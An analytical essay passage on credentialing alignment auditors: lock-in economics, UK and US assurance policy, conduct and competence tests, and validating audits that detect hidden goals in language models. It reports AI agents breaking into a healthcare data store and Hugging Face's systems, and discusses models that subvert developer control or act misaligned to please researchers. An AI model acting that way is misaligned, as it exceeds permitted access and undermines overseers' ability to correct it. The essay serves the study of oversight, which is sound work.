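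W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) presents a mathematical model in which a technology becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. A few early and partly accidental choices can then decide which technology wins, even if it is the worse one.

A simplified version works for audit methods. Let a method's value to a firm be its merit plus 0.5 for every other firm using it, since a common method makes it easier to hire staff, share tools and explain reports to clients. The old method has a merit of 6 and the new one a merit of 10. Thirteen firms use the old method, so each gets 6 + (0.5 × 12) = 12. A firm that switched alone would get only 10, so none does, although all thirteen would get 16 if they switched together.

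Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that harmful lock-in is much rarer than such models suggest. *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) re-examined the evidence on keyboards and found that Dvorak had probably been involved in the Navy tests, and that a more careful government trial in 1956 had given no reason to switch. They also argued that if a change would benefit everyone, somebody can profit by organising it. With the invented numbers, the first firm to switch loses 2, the second loses 1, the third breaks even and every firm after that gains, so a company selling the new method could cover the early losses cheaply.

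But this remedy works only if firms are free to accept the better offer. Suppose only firms using the listed method can keep their accreditation, and accreditation brings in work worth 8. Staying with the old, listed method is then worth 20 to a firm. Switching is worth 10 to a firm that moves alone and 16 to each firm if all thirteen move at once. Firms therefore do better by keeping the old method even if the whole industry could switch together, and only the body that wrote the list can fix that.

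Liebowitz and Margolis therefore give good reasons to doubt that auditors left to themselves would get stuck with bad methods. Their reply is much less reassuring about a list that decides which auditors get paid. In later work, they also distinguished regrettable outcomes from mistakes. If a body lists the best methods known in 2027 and someone invents a better one in 2029, the original list was not a mistake, but it was a mistake if the body didn't adopt an available, workable way of revising the list quickly.

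A credential based on results, with the choice of technique left to the firm, would avoid most of the risk of locking in current techniques. But examiners would need an agreed way to tell good results from bad ones, which auditors lack. A certifying body could already issue a credential based on a list of techniques, but that kind is the most likely to lock them in.

### What practitioners think of imperfect standards

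New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools and specifies a measure auditors must use, the "impact ratio", which is borrowed from federal civil rights law. An auditor divides the rate at which the tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. As one practitioner told Groves and colleagues, the metric leaves out accuracy. A tool that picked candidates at random would score almost perfectly. Auditors can report other measures as well, but they can't drop this one until the city changes its rules.

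The 15 people whom Groves and colleagues interviewed between November 2024 and February 2025 disagreed about whether a flawed standard like this is better than none. Some thought even an imperfect standard gives people a shared direction and gets companies used to having audits. Others feared that a poor standard, adopted even for a short time, would turn assurance into symbolic compliance and cost the profession its credibility. (Whether audits elsewhere have gone that way is a matter of evidence in its own right.)

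They disagree partly about how easily a bad standard can be replaced with a better one. People who expect quick revision can treat the first version as a draft, but those who expect it to last have good reason to fight over it or block it.

Interviewees also expected credentials to go out of date. AI systems change faster than exams do, and a change in the law can make a qualification useless if it trained people to check compliance with the old rules. Broader requirements would last longer but show less about what the holder can do. One interviewee wanted a credential general enough to survive a fast-moving field, "but also precise enough that it actually has any meaning at all".

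An early credential might even send the wrong signal. People with years of experience have little reason to sit an exam, and one interviewee said many "in the trenches" didn't need another certificate. Groves and colleagues suggest that if these people stay away and newcomers sign up, the certificate could come to mark people who lack practical experience. This is the reverse of the lemons argument, in which the credential identifies the careful firms. A legal requirement would bring the experts in, but it would also make the exam's contents hard to change.

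Despite this, nearly all the interviewees thought some form of accreditation or certification would be beneficial. Their view deserves some weight because they know the weaknesses of their own trade, but less than a neutral panel's would. They included the heads of BABL AI and ForHumanity, which train and certify auditors, and many interviewees thought their own organisation was best placed to do the certifying. They also came mostly from other kinds of AI assurance, and only two of the 13 whose field the study gives worked on model evaluations.

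Groves and colleagues write that the lack of definitive evidence about which assurance activities work "should not delay efforts" to use assurance against risk, and they want frameworks that can change as evidence arrives. But using audits differs from credentialing auditors, and they are more cautious about standards. They warn that many emerging standards already specify metrics only weakly connected to how systems behave in practice, which could create an "illusion of oversight".

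The car seat belt, one of the examples Groves and colleagues use, supports both sides. A Volvo engineer designed the three-point belt in 1959, and the company ran crash tests to show that it worked. Other manufacturers copied it, and legislation followed. Groves and colleagues conclude that standards for AI assurance should also grow out of empirical research, which is close to what supporters of delay are asking for. But opponents of delay can point out that Britain didn't require drivers to wear seat belts until 1983, 24 years after Volvo designed its belt.

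### Britain's decision to start with ethics and skills

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) covers every kind of AI assurance, from bias audits to risk assessments. The government had a commercial motive for getting it right, since it valued the industry at £1.01 billion in 2024 and thought it could reach £18.8 billion by 2035. But it couldn't tell how good the industry's services were. Certificates already existed, but their quality was hard to judge, and none came from an organisation that the national accreditation body had accredited. The government compared three ways of raising standards.

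| Route | What it would approve | Expected benefit | Obstacle in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | Individuals, through certification or a register | Firms could show that their staff have the right skills | No agreement on what those skills are, and little suitable training |
| Process certification | A specific procedure, such as a bias audit or performance test | More consistent services that clients can compare | New standards that few firms have adopted, high costs, and services tailored to each client |
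| Accreditation | Assurance firms | A mark of credibility, with recognition abroad | Services too varied for general requirements, and few standards to assess firms against |

The government concluded that the market was too immature for process certification or accreditation to deliver their full benefits. Its objections to process certification apply especially strongly to alignment audits. Best practice was still emerging, and certifying a process "may risk inferring consensus where it does not exist". Certification is also slow and static, which makes it harder for a certified firm to change its methods as practice improves. Officials cited a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, a certification scheme for secure computer products, in which approval took six months to a year on average, longer than frontier developers go between model releases.

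Accreditation failed for the more basic reason that accreditors must assess firms against standards, and the available standards were few and narrow. The government thought the most feasible near-term step for firms might be accredited certification of their management systems, which would not test their audits.

The government thought professionalisation, the remaining option, had the greatest near-term potential, but said that setting up a regulated body and a professional standard immediately "may be premature". It chose to convene a consortium that would start with a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of skills and competencies, and map what information auditors need from the companies they examine. A separate £11 million fund would support new assurance methods. A certification or registration scheme for individuals could come later.

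The order makes sense because a profession can adopt a code of ethics, or rules on who pays the auditor, before it agrees on methods. Setting skill requirements that early is harder, since a list of competencies can turn into a list of approved techniques. The government suggested that certification might begin with auditing because it was "relatively mature", but it was comparing auditing with the rest of AI assurance, where the better-developed methods test for things like bias. If officials thought even that wider market was too unsettled for accreditation, they would have had more reason to think so of alignment auditing.

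The consortium took nine months to appear. The government announced it in June 2026, with BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, as its leader. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the other core members: the national accreditation and standards bodies, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute (the research institute where Groves works), the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. None of the organisations specialises in testing frontier models for hidden goals.

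The consortium divided its work into five strands. In its first year, it is to produce the code of ethics, a process for registering practitioners, the skills framework, and a set of requirements on access to information. It will also make recommendations on data standards, on compatibility with other countries' rules, and on how the profession should grow. It has left open whether people should eventually earn a certificate or join a register.

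By late September 2026 the code and the skills framework were still in progress, according to techUK. The fund was also late, since the roadmap had promised a first round of applications in the spring, and in September techUK was still asking what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". The National Physical Laboratory had launched a Centre for AI Measurement to give assurance a firmer scientific basis, and the centre may do more for alignment auditing than anything else on the list.

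Emma Logan, deputy president of BCS, told a conference in Edinburgh that month that the field was still emerging but that organisations were "becoming desperate for assurance" (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). In a BCS survey, four in five members wanted some form of recognised ethical training or certification. Before the government put it in charge of the consortium, BCS had called for a register of assurance professionals, and it would be an obvious choice to run one.

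### Who sets the methods in the meantime

Waiting keeps the choice of methods open only if nobody else is making it, and developers are already making some of it. Anthropic built Petri, a leading auditing agent that Sheshadri and colleagues ran on their models, and released it as open-source software. Its researchers also helped write AuditBench, which provides a leading set of models for testing such tools. Both are useful, and outsiders can inspect and improve them, but an auditor who learned the trade this year will have learned much of it from a company that auditors are supposed to examine.

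Developers also influence methods through the access they give auditors. If a company offers a chat window but no weights, auditors will get better at asking questions and have no chance to practise interpretability. After a few years, questioning will have the longer track record, and an accreditor who has waited for proven methods will find that they are the ones developers were willing to permit. British assurance providers have already told the UK government that they struggle to get the information they need. In a related warning, interviewees told Groves and colleagues that without a trusted body to judge quality, people whose main concern lies elsewhere could take control of the industry.

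Supporters of waiting can fairly reply that a method that spreads because a developer gave it away is easier to abandon than one an accreditor requires. If a university group publishes something better than Petri, any audit firm can adopt it immediately. Official processes are also open to developers' influence. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), Britain's consortium has an industry advisory group, led by techUK, that represents the companies "building, buying and deploying AI". Some of those companies will be audited.

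The choice between these risks depends heavily on timing. Suppose accrediting auditors now would add 1 unit of value a year to audits, mostly by keeping out incompetent firms, and a better method will arrive in two years and add 3 units a year. If the authorities wait for that method before they accredit anyone, they give up 2 units. If they accredit now and then take more than eight months to add the new method to their list, they lose more than that. The International Organization for Standardization reviews its standards at least every five years. A method that arrived at a random point in a five-year cycle would wait two and a half years on average, which would lose 7.5 units.

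On those numbers waiting is much the better choice, but the calculation assumes that unaccredited firms will adopt the better method as soon as it appears, which they may not. If it needs training data that developers won't hand over, or tends to find flaws that are expensive to fix, it could go unused for years even without an official list to hold it back. The authorities would then have given up the 2 units and gained nothing. A mistaken clearance could also do far more harm than these units allow for. O'Sullivan reported in September that, according to the Australian government, OpenAI's agents had broken into a national store of healthcare data in June, and that the company said it had discovered this only in August.

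The argument for delay is strong against a credential that lists techniques, but much weaker against rules on access, payment and conflicts of interest. Delay is also useful only if someone outside the companies spends the time comparing methods in public, with the right to demand what the comparison requires. Britain has made a start on this comparison through its measurement centre, but it has so far promised only to map what access auditors need and to "explore levers" for getting it. California has little time, because it must publish its criteria for verification organisations by May 2027 even if auditors still disagree.

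A policy of waiting should also specify when the wait ends. The British roadmap calls the market "not yet mature enough" for process certification and accreditation, but gives no test for deciding when it has become mature enough.

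## The case for a limited and expiring credential

Instead of waiting indefinitely, an accreditor could certify only what it can already judge, such as whether an auditor owns shares in the developer, keeps usable records and understands its own statistics. It can't yet judge with much confidence whether the auditor's tools would detect a hidden goal. A limited credential would include a plain statement that it doesn't cover that ability, and it would expire.

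Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) come closest to this position in published work, in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They would first require what an overseer can already verify, such as expertise and documented quality management, and add validated methods as these emerge. They are writing about AI evaluation in general and think the debate already focuses too much on frontier models. Two of them work at Rumman Chowdhury's evaluation company, which could seek designation as a verification organization. They also want a standards body to define "approved testing methods", which could bring back the fixed list of techniques that supporters of delay fear. A stricter version of the middle position would omit the approved methods.

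### Certifying conduct

A conduct-only credential covers independence, disclosure, record-keeping, the handling of secrets and basic statistics. Its nearest existing model is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Transluce, the lab that founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, describes AEF-1 as a "standard and checklist" on its *Governance* page. AEF-1 covers matters such as who the evaluators are, what access they get and what limits the developer puts on publication, but it leaves the choice of tests to the evaluators. According to Kalkar and colleagues, one of its rules is that people should stay out of an evaluation if they or their immediate family directly hold shares in the company.

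*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter the AI Evaluator Forum published that September, says that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. On the day it was published, Anthropic named Accenture, one of its biggest customers, as its first embedded evaluator. An accreditor that applied the letter's condition on commercial business would have had to refuse to accredit Accenture for that job or explain why the business wasn't significant.

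Rules on handling sensitive information securely might also get auditors better access. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note that evaluators working on site are likely to come across such information, sometimes by accident. They suggest vetting staff and limiting what evaluators can take away. If an accreditor had already checked an audit firm's vetting and security, a developer would have one less reason to refuse the firm access.

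Disclosure matters most when an audit has gone badly. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators couldn't query the model involved and had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A conduct rule would require every auditor to report limits like these. Kalkar and colleagues would also have auditors record a plan before testing and separate planned results from later exploration, which makes it harder to run many tests and report only the striking results.

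Examiners can test statistical competence because the questions have right answers. In the earlier example, 3,000 clean conversations put the failure rate below about 0.1%, assuming the conversations were independent. But an auditor's software might generate them from only 30 instructions, 100 from each, and conversations that start from the same instruction resemble one another. If the correlation within each group is 0.1, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (99 × 0.1) = 10.9, which leaves the equivalent of 275 independent conversations and raises the upper limit to about 1.1%. A candidate who misses this will overstate clean results, whatever tools they use.

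Conduct rules can have loopholes. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An accreditor could close those gaps with better drafting. It is harder to deal with a firm that is honest, well organized and secure but bad at finding problems.

### Testing auditors without choosing their tools

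A competence test would expose some of those firms. Examiners would give each candidate a set of models, some with planted flaws and some without, and let the candidate use any technique. They would mark only the answers, so a firm with a better tool could use it at the next test without a committee's approval.

Others have also left the choice of methods open. NIST, the American standards agency, has outlined an AI testing standard meant to help people design their own tests. It doesn't expect the draft to prescribe particular methods, because they are changing too fast. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes "open-ended" assessments in which outsiders choose their own methods and so may catch what the developer's methods missed. The Forum acknowledges that results are hard to compare without technical standards.

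Firms may also assign their best people to the exam and leave the paying work to juniors. Kalkar and colleagues propose an answer from forensic science, where some laboratories mix test cases into routine work so that staff don't know which cases are real. A developer could similarly give an auditor a model with a planted flaw and present it as an ordinary job. This would be expensive, because an alignment audit can occupy a team for weeks and the developer would need convincing training records to hide the test.

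Even a well-run test can mislead, because firms will learn what sort of flaw examiners like to plant and prepare for it. Kalkar and colleagues also warn that someone can apply a method properly and still reach a conclusion the method doesn't support.

### How laboratories get accredited for named tests

Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 covers the specific tests listed in a laboratory's schedule, not its testing in general. A laboratory accredited to measure lead in drinking water may also measure lead in paint, but it can't present the paint result as accredited.

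Under the standard, a laboratory that uses a published standard method has to show that it can carry it out, but it must validate any methods that it invents, alters or uses outside their intended purpose. The standard suggests several ways to validate a method, and most have a rough equivalent in alignment auditing.

| Ways to validate a laboratory method | Equivalent for an alignment audit | Difficulty |
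|---|---|---|
| Measure a reference material whose true value is known | Audit a model with a planted flaw | Flaws that arise by accident may look different |
| Vary the conditions and see whether the result holds | Repeat the audit with reworded prompts | The model may react to the wording itself |
| Compare the result with another method's | Check a finding from inside the model against its training data | Neither method may be validated |
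| Compare results between laboratories | Have several firms audit the same model | The developer must give them all the same access |

Accreditors can also grant a "flexible scope", which lets a laboratory add or change methods within an approved type of work, as long as it validates each change and keeps its list of methods up to date. This would suit a field where useful tools appear every few months. But it relies on the laboratory's skill at validation, which is what alignment auditors most lack, so granting them a flexible scope today would mostly mean trusting their judgement.

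A strict accreditor would therefore refuse to list "detecting hidden goals" as a test, but it could list something narrower. In the imagined audit, the firm suspected that the model wrote weaker letters in favour of AI regulation than against it. A laboratory could validate a test that measures this gap on a fixed set of requests with a fixed scoring rule. The schedule would still not cover thinking to look for the gap, which is the harder part of the job.

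### A scope statement for an alignment auditor

Kalkar and colleagues would designate auditors for defined categories of work, so that a firm approved to assess classroom tutors couldn't automatically assess cyber capabilities. They would also have evaluators disclose when no reliable method exists for a question. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published on a Canadian government site, similarly advises evaluators to state what an evaluation is for and which contexts its results apply to. A credential for alignment auditors should go further and list the conclusions that the holder is not recognised to draw. For an invented firm, it might read like this:

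> We provisionally recognise Hallam Audit Ltd, from 1 March 2027, to examine text-based language models, with access to their weights, for tendencies that their developers did not intend. We have checked its independence, records, security and use of statistics, but we have not approved its methods. In January 2027 it examined 20 models using methods of its own choice. We had planted hidden flaws in 12 of them. It found 7 of the 12 and reported a flaw in 1 of the 8 sound models. These results may not carry over to other models or other kinds of flaw. We do not recognise Hallam Audit to conclude that a model is safe or aligned, or that it has no hidden goals. This recognition also does not cover groups of interacting agents, models that Hallam Audit can reach only through a chat window, or a developer's compliance with the law. When Hallam Audit finds nothing, it must report what it looked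 for, what access the developer refused and which kinds of planted flaw it missed in our test. Its findings apply only to the version it examined. It must stop relying on any method within 30 days of our announcing that the method has failed validation. This recognition ends on 31 August 2027 unless Hallam Audit passes a new test on models it has not seen.

Printing the test score is the most debatable part of this proposal. Some readers will take seven out of twelve as the firm's detection rate, although the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 85% even for flaws of the same kind. It still seems better to print the score, along with the types of flaw the firm missed, because otherwise a client couldn't tell a firm that found seven flaws from one that found eleven.

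The exclusions would limit what an auditor could certify. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers must be able to make about "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developer's control: training gave the model no incentive for subversion, strong tests suggest that it has no propensity for it, it never attempted it in internal use, and its reasoning would reveal it. Hallam Audit could report what the training records and logs contained and how thoroughly it had looked, but it couldn't certify that the model had no propensity for subversion.

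Auditors could also use a long list of exclusions as an excuse, since clients can hardly blame them for missing something their credential never covered. The accreditor should therefore still require firms to do the work behind any conclusion they exclude. Even if Hallam Audit's credential excluded conclusions about hidden goals, the firm would still have to search for them competently and report how it did so.

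### Expiry dates and retired methods

An expiry date stops a firm from relying for years on one good result. Kalkar and colleagues point to a privacy credential that holders must renew every two years, but they also cite a tracker showing that leading labs average about two months between model releases. At that rate, one lab would release about 12 models in two years. If each release had a 5% chance of making the exam badly out of date, the chance of this happening at least once would be 46% within two years (1 − 0.95¹²) and 14% within six months, or three releases. Laboratory accreditation can run in five-year cycles, over which the chance would be 79%.

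Frequent retesting has drawbacks. It is a heavier burden on a firm of six people than on a large consultancy, and examiners under pressure may reuse old models until the test becomes a formality. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a similar rule for audits, under which findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically once an important one no longer holds. An accreditor could combine the two by also requiring an early retest after a major change in how developers build models.

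A provisional scheme ends for every firm unless the authorities adopt it again, whereas an expired credential affects only one firm. This lets legislators try a credential without committing to it permanently. Connecticut created a similar pilot in May 2026, under which the state can approve up to five verification organisations. Renewal could become automatic, however. Kalkar and colleagues note that companies verified under the pilot can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases, so those companies will have a reason to lobby for its renewal. The authorities could guard against automatic renewal by announcing at the start what results would end the scheme.

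The credential approves no methods, but accredited firms will still choose tools and rely on them, so someone should be able to stop them from using one that has failed. A bill in Ohio would let the state revoke a verification organisation's licence if its methods become obsolete. As a way to decide when a method has failed, Kalkar and colleagues point to the "scientific foundation reviews" of forensic science, in which reviewers assess the evidence behind a technique and its limits.

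This rule could fail because nobody does the reviews. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the institutions their plan needs, including those that would validate methods, don't yet exist or have no mandate for the work. The rule could also be too strict. A tool that misses most flaws by itself may still provide a useful first clue, so the accreditor should let firms use it but not base a conclusion on it. If every method for some question failed, a firm facing a legal deadline would need to be able to report that nobody can answer the question. Kalkar and colleagues would make "insufficient evidence" a valid result, which also stops developers from gaining by withholding information.

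### A board that keeps rewriting the rules

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that creating auditing standards is "actively harmful" because standards multiply, contradict one another and go out of date. It proposes a standing board that would continually revise audit methods and standards, like the boards for accounting rules. The board would involve developers, auditors, governments and people harmed by AI systems. It would also have auditors examine how a company builds its models and how seriously its staff take safety, as inspectors do in aviation and nuclear power.

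Examples from Manheim and colleagues show how quickly a fixed standard can become outdated. In less than a year, OpenAI changed the model underlying ChatGPT and then added image handling. In early 2023, programs such as AutoGPT linked several copies of a language model to carry out plans with many steps. According to Manheim and colleagues, no one auditing the model internally had foreseen this use or tested for it. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), a RAND working paper, proposed a similar body for the European Union.

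The board could take responsibility for retiring methods and setting new exams, but this would give companies a single body to influence. Manheim and colleagues cite the capture of standards in the drug industry as a warning. Constant revision would also make it hard to compare this year's audits with last year's. The case for revision is much stronger for technical rules than for rules of conduct, since a ban on owning shares in the company under audit won't go out of date when a new model appears. Legislators could reasonably write conduct rules into law and leave technical rules to the board.

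### Keeping the field open to newcomers

Any credential favours people who already have a track record. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy and Technology that evaluators and company staff share so many social ties and ideas that they risk becoming a "monoculture". Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, a small firm without a compliance department could meet the quality requirements with detailed protocols and declarations of interest. Specialists could work under an accredited organisation that remained accountable for the audit. A common fund would offer grants to new entrants. Where several firms qualified, rotation or competition would spread the work among them.

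An exam graded without regard to methods also helps, because anyone could take it. A doctoral student who found ten of the twelve planted flaws would have a better claim to auditing work than a large consultancy that found four.

People without a credential should also stay free to test models and publish what they find. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where experts called for legal protections for outside evaluators. If those protections covered only credentialed firms, the scheme could silence some of the people most likely to notice what accredited auditors miss. Under the subcontracting route, an accredited firm might simply rent out its name. This would be easier to catch if every report named the people who did the work.

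### Objections from both sides

People who would rather wait object that outsiders will read any credential as a safety seal. Hallam Audit's statement explains at length what the recognition doesn't mean, but a headline would shorten this to "independently audited". Kalkar and colleagues would require a public statement of the limits with every evaluation, and an accreditor could forbid developers to mention the credential without its exclusions, but it couldn't stop journalists or investors from doing so. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned that a poorly built system could do more to protect AI companies than people. If readers ignore the exclusions, a limited credential could be worse than none, because it would raise their confidence without improving anyone's ability to find hidden goals.

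People who want accreditation now object that a credential with no requirements for methods sets no real minimum standard. They are right about a credential that covers only conduct. A hasty firm can disclose its interests and secure its files as well as a careful one, so the credential wouldn't help buyers who can't tell the two apart. It would keep out firms with conflicts of interest but admit most of the incompetent ones.

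Adding the competence test changes this if careful firms are much better at finding flaws than quick ones. Suppose a firm must find at least six of twelve planted flaws to pass, and a careful firm has a 60% chance of finding each flaw while a quick firm has a 30% chance. About 84% of careful firms would pass, and 12% of quick ones. If equal numbers of each took the test, careful firms would make up 88% of those accredited, above the 80% needed in the earlier example for careful audits to stay in business. If the chances were 50% and 40%, careful firms would make up only 65%, and the market would fail as before. Both calculations assume that firms good at finding planted flaws are also good at finding real ones.

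## What would show that an alignment audit works

An exam on planted flaws can show that one firm is better than another, but not that the methods they both use are good enough to rely on. An accreditor that vouches for a method also needs evidence that the method is reliable enough. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute), called the science "too nascent" for outside evaluations to certify that a system is safe. Forensic science has the most developed account of what evidence would be enough.

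### Two kinds of validity

In 2015 President Obama asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) what more scientists could do to make forensic evidence valid. Examiners had been telling juries that a hair or a bite mark matched a suspect, often without knowing how many such matches were wrong. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) distinguishes two kinds of validity. Foundational validity means that studies have shown a method to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with measured error rates that suit its intended use. Validity as applied means that a particular examiner can use the method reliably and did so in the case at hand.

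An alignment audit would have foundational validity if studies showed that teams that question a model, search its training data and examine its internal activity find hidden goals at a known rate. It would have validity as applied if the six people in the imagined firm had shown that they could do this and had kept notes that let someone else check their work. Hallam Audit's score of seven planted flaws out of twelve is evidence about the firm, but PCAST says that proficiency tests like this aren't meant to estimate a method's error rate. They can also be too easy. The president of the leading American company that sells them to forensic laboratories said publicly that the laboratories prefer easy ones.

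Accreditation can't establish a method's foundational validity. PCAST lists it, with certification, codes of ethics and standard protocols, among the good practices that "cannot substitute for actual evidence of scientific validity and reliability". Twenty-six organisations and individuals sent PCAST written responses. Many forensic organisations argued that a method could be shown valid without testing it on known cases, but PCAST (2017) replied that none of them had identified another way to do it.

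How to test a method depends on how much judgement it involves. Researchers can validate a fixed procedure one step at a time. If the result depends on judgement, they have to give many examiners many cases with known answers and count the mistakes, as the FBI did with 169 fingerprint examiners and 744 pairs of prints. Since an alignment auditor has to decide what to look for, researchers need to test whole audits as well as the tools.

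PCAST also sets conditions for such studies. The examiners, and anyone they deal with, must not know the answers. The researchers must fix the design in advance, people with no stake in the result must run or oversee the study, and separate groups must reach similar conclusions. The independence condition would be awkward for alignment auditing because Anthropic helped make the field's tools and test models.

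### Sensitivity and specificity on blind cases

Sensitivity is the share of flawed models that an audit flags, and specificity is the share of sound models that it clears. A study has to measure both, because an auditor who flags every model has perfect sensitivity but does not distinguish flawed models from sound ones.

Suppose auditors catch 17 of 20 planted flaws. That is a sensitivity of 85%, but because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 97%. Even a perfect score couldn't rule out a miss rate near 14%, because auditors who miss 14% of flaws still have about a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5% takes 59 straight successes.

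| Flawed models audited without a miss | Highest miss rate still plausible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

The table assumes that the cases are independent. Fifty-nine models that share a handful of flaws provide less evidence than 59 independent cases would, and conversations generated from the same instruction have the same problem. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, so showing that the false-alarm rate is below 5% also requires at least 59 sound models.

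Models known to be sound are hard to find, because even a model that nobody has tampered with may have tendencies its developer didn't intend. An auditor who reports one of these tendencies would be penalised for a correct finding, so examiners should try to reproduce each reported flaw before counting it as a false alarm. Auditors can also cause the misbehaviour they report. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that some models act misaligned to please the researchers studying them.

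Auditors shouldn't know how many of the models are flawed, or be able to pick the flaw from a list. In some studies of firearms examiners, the gun that had fired each bullet was always among the choices. PCAST found that these studies understated the rates of false positives and inconclusive results by more than a factor of 100.

Inconclusive audits can distort a score too. Suppose an auditor examines 20 flawed models, gives no verdict on 12 and catches seven of the other eight. The auditor's sensitivity is 88% if the study counts only the models that received a verdict, but 35% if it counts all 20. A validation study should publish both figures.

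A single sensitivity figure also doesn't show how strong the flaws were. An audit might catch nearly every model that writes slanted letters half the time and almost none that does so once in a thousand letters, and the average would describe neither case. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured changes in models' behaviour after creating changes of known strength, by further training two small models on medical advice and varying the harmful share from none to all. A study of audits could vary its planted flaws in the same way. When Kaplan's method finds no change, it also gives the largest change it could have missed, which would be useful to include in the report of any audit that finds no flaws.

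Quick screening tests can lower an audit's sensitivity without anyone noticing. AISI described running light automated tests first and doing slower work only when those raised a concern. It treated the number of cases the light tests miss as an open question. If a screen catches 70% of flawed models and the full audit catches 85% of the flawed models that reach it, the whole process catches only about 60%.

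### How much a clean audit should reassure anyone

The chance that a model is misaligned despite a clean audit depends partly on how common misalignment was before the audit. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are misaligned, and the audit has 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The auditors flag 85 of the misaligned models and miss 15. They clear 810 of the 900 sound models and wrongly flag 90. Of the 825 cleared models, 15 are misaligned, so a clean audit lowers the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 1.8%. Of the 175 flagged models, 90 are sound, so slightly more than half of the alarms are false.

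Those are good results for an audit, if the error rates are right. If the true sensitivity is 62%, the lower end of the interval for 17 catches out of 20, a model that passes the audit still has about a 4.5% chance of being misaligned.

The starting figure of 10% is invented, and informed people would disagree about the real one. Jurors likewise disagree about how likely the defendant was to be guilty before they heard about the match. PCAST notes that some commentators would tell jurors the measured error rates and let them combine these with the other evidence. An auditor could do the same for a regulator, but only if someone has measured the audit's error rates.

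### Agreement between auditors given the same evidence

Two competent teams with the same evidence should usually reach the same conclusion. If they don't, the verdict depends on which team the developer hired.

The percentage of cases on which two audit firms agree is misleading when most models pass, because the firms would often agree by chance. Suppose two firms examine the same 100 models and each flags 10. If five models appear on both lists, both firms clear 85, so they agree on 90. But two firms that each flagged 10 models at random would agree on about 82, because (0.1 × 0.1) + (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.82.

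Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each firm had flagged 50 models and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa would have been 0.8. Because kappa varies so much with the mix of models, a study should also publish the full table of verdicts. Kappa is undefined when both firms clear every model, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

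Suppose one firm reports that a model opposes AI regulation and another reports that the same model flatters its users. Researchers who only count flags would record that the firms agree, even though they reported different problems. Researchers should also compare what the auditors found.

One way to compare audit teams is to give them all the same transcripts, training documents and readings of internal activity, which would test how they interpret evidence. Another is to give each team the same model and the same access and let it gather its own evidence. If teams agree when they are given the same evidence but disagree when they gather their own, the weakness is in how they search.

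A team's findings should also be consistent across repeated audits of the same model. Kaplan compares two sets of answers from one unchanged model to measure how much apparent change is noise. An examiner could similarly give a firm the same model twice, several months apart and under different names.

A good kappa can't make up for poor sensitivity, since auditors with the same blind spot will agree.

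### From planted flaws to natural ones

PCAST requires test cases that resemble real ones, and planted flaws may not qualify. It accepted software for analysing mixed DNA samples, but only when the DNA came from three people and the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of it. Validation of an alignment audit would need similar limits on the kinds of flaw, how researchers planted them and how often the flaws appeared.

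Auditors tested on planted flaws may detect traces of the planting rather than the flaws themselves. Researchers often plant a flaw by fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on a narrow set of examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 models fine-tuned this way with that of the originals. The differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even when the models were processing unrelated text. Ordinary training uses far more varied data and, according to the paper, probably leaves weaker and more spread-out traces. An auditor who passes a test by spotting traces of fine-tuning may be unable to find a flaw that developed during ordinary training.

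*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the way a model acquires a flaw affects how easily auditing tools find it. The researchers used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and tuned the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The training method still made a large difference. One tool, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, identified the quirk on average 41% of the time in models trained directly to have it and 16% of the time in models that learned it by imitating a directly trained model. Quirks worked into a model's normal training were often among the hardest to find.

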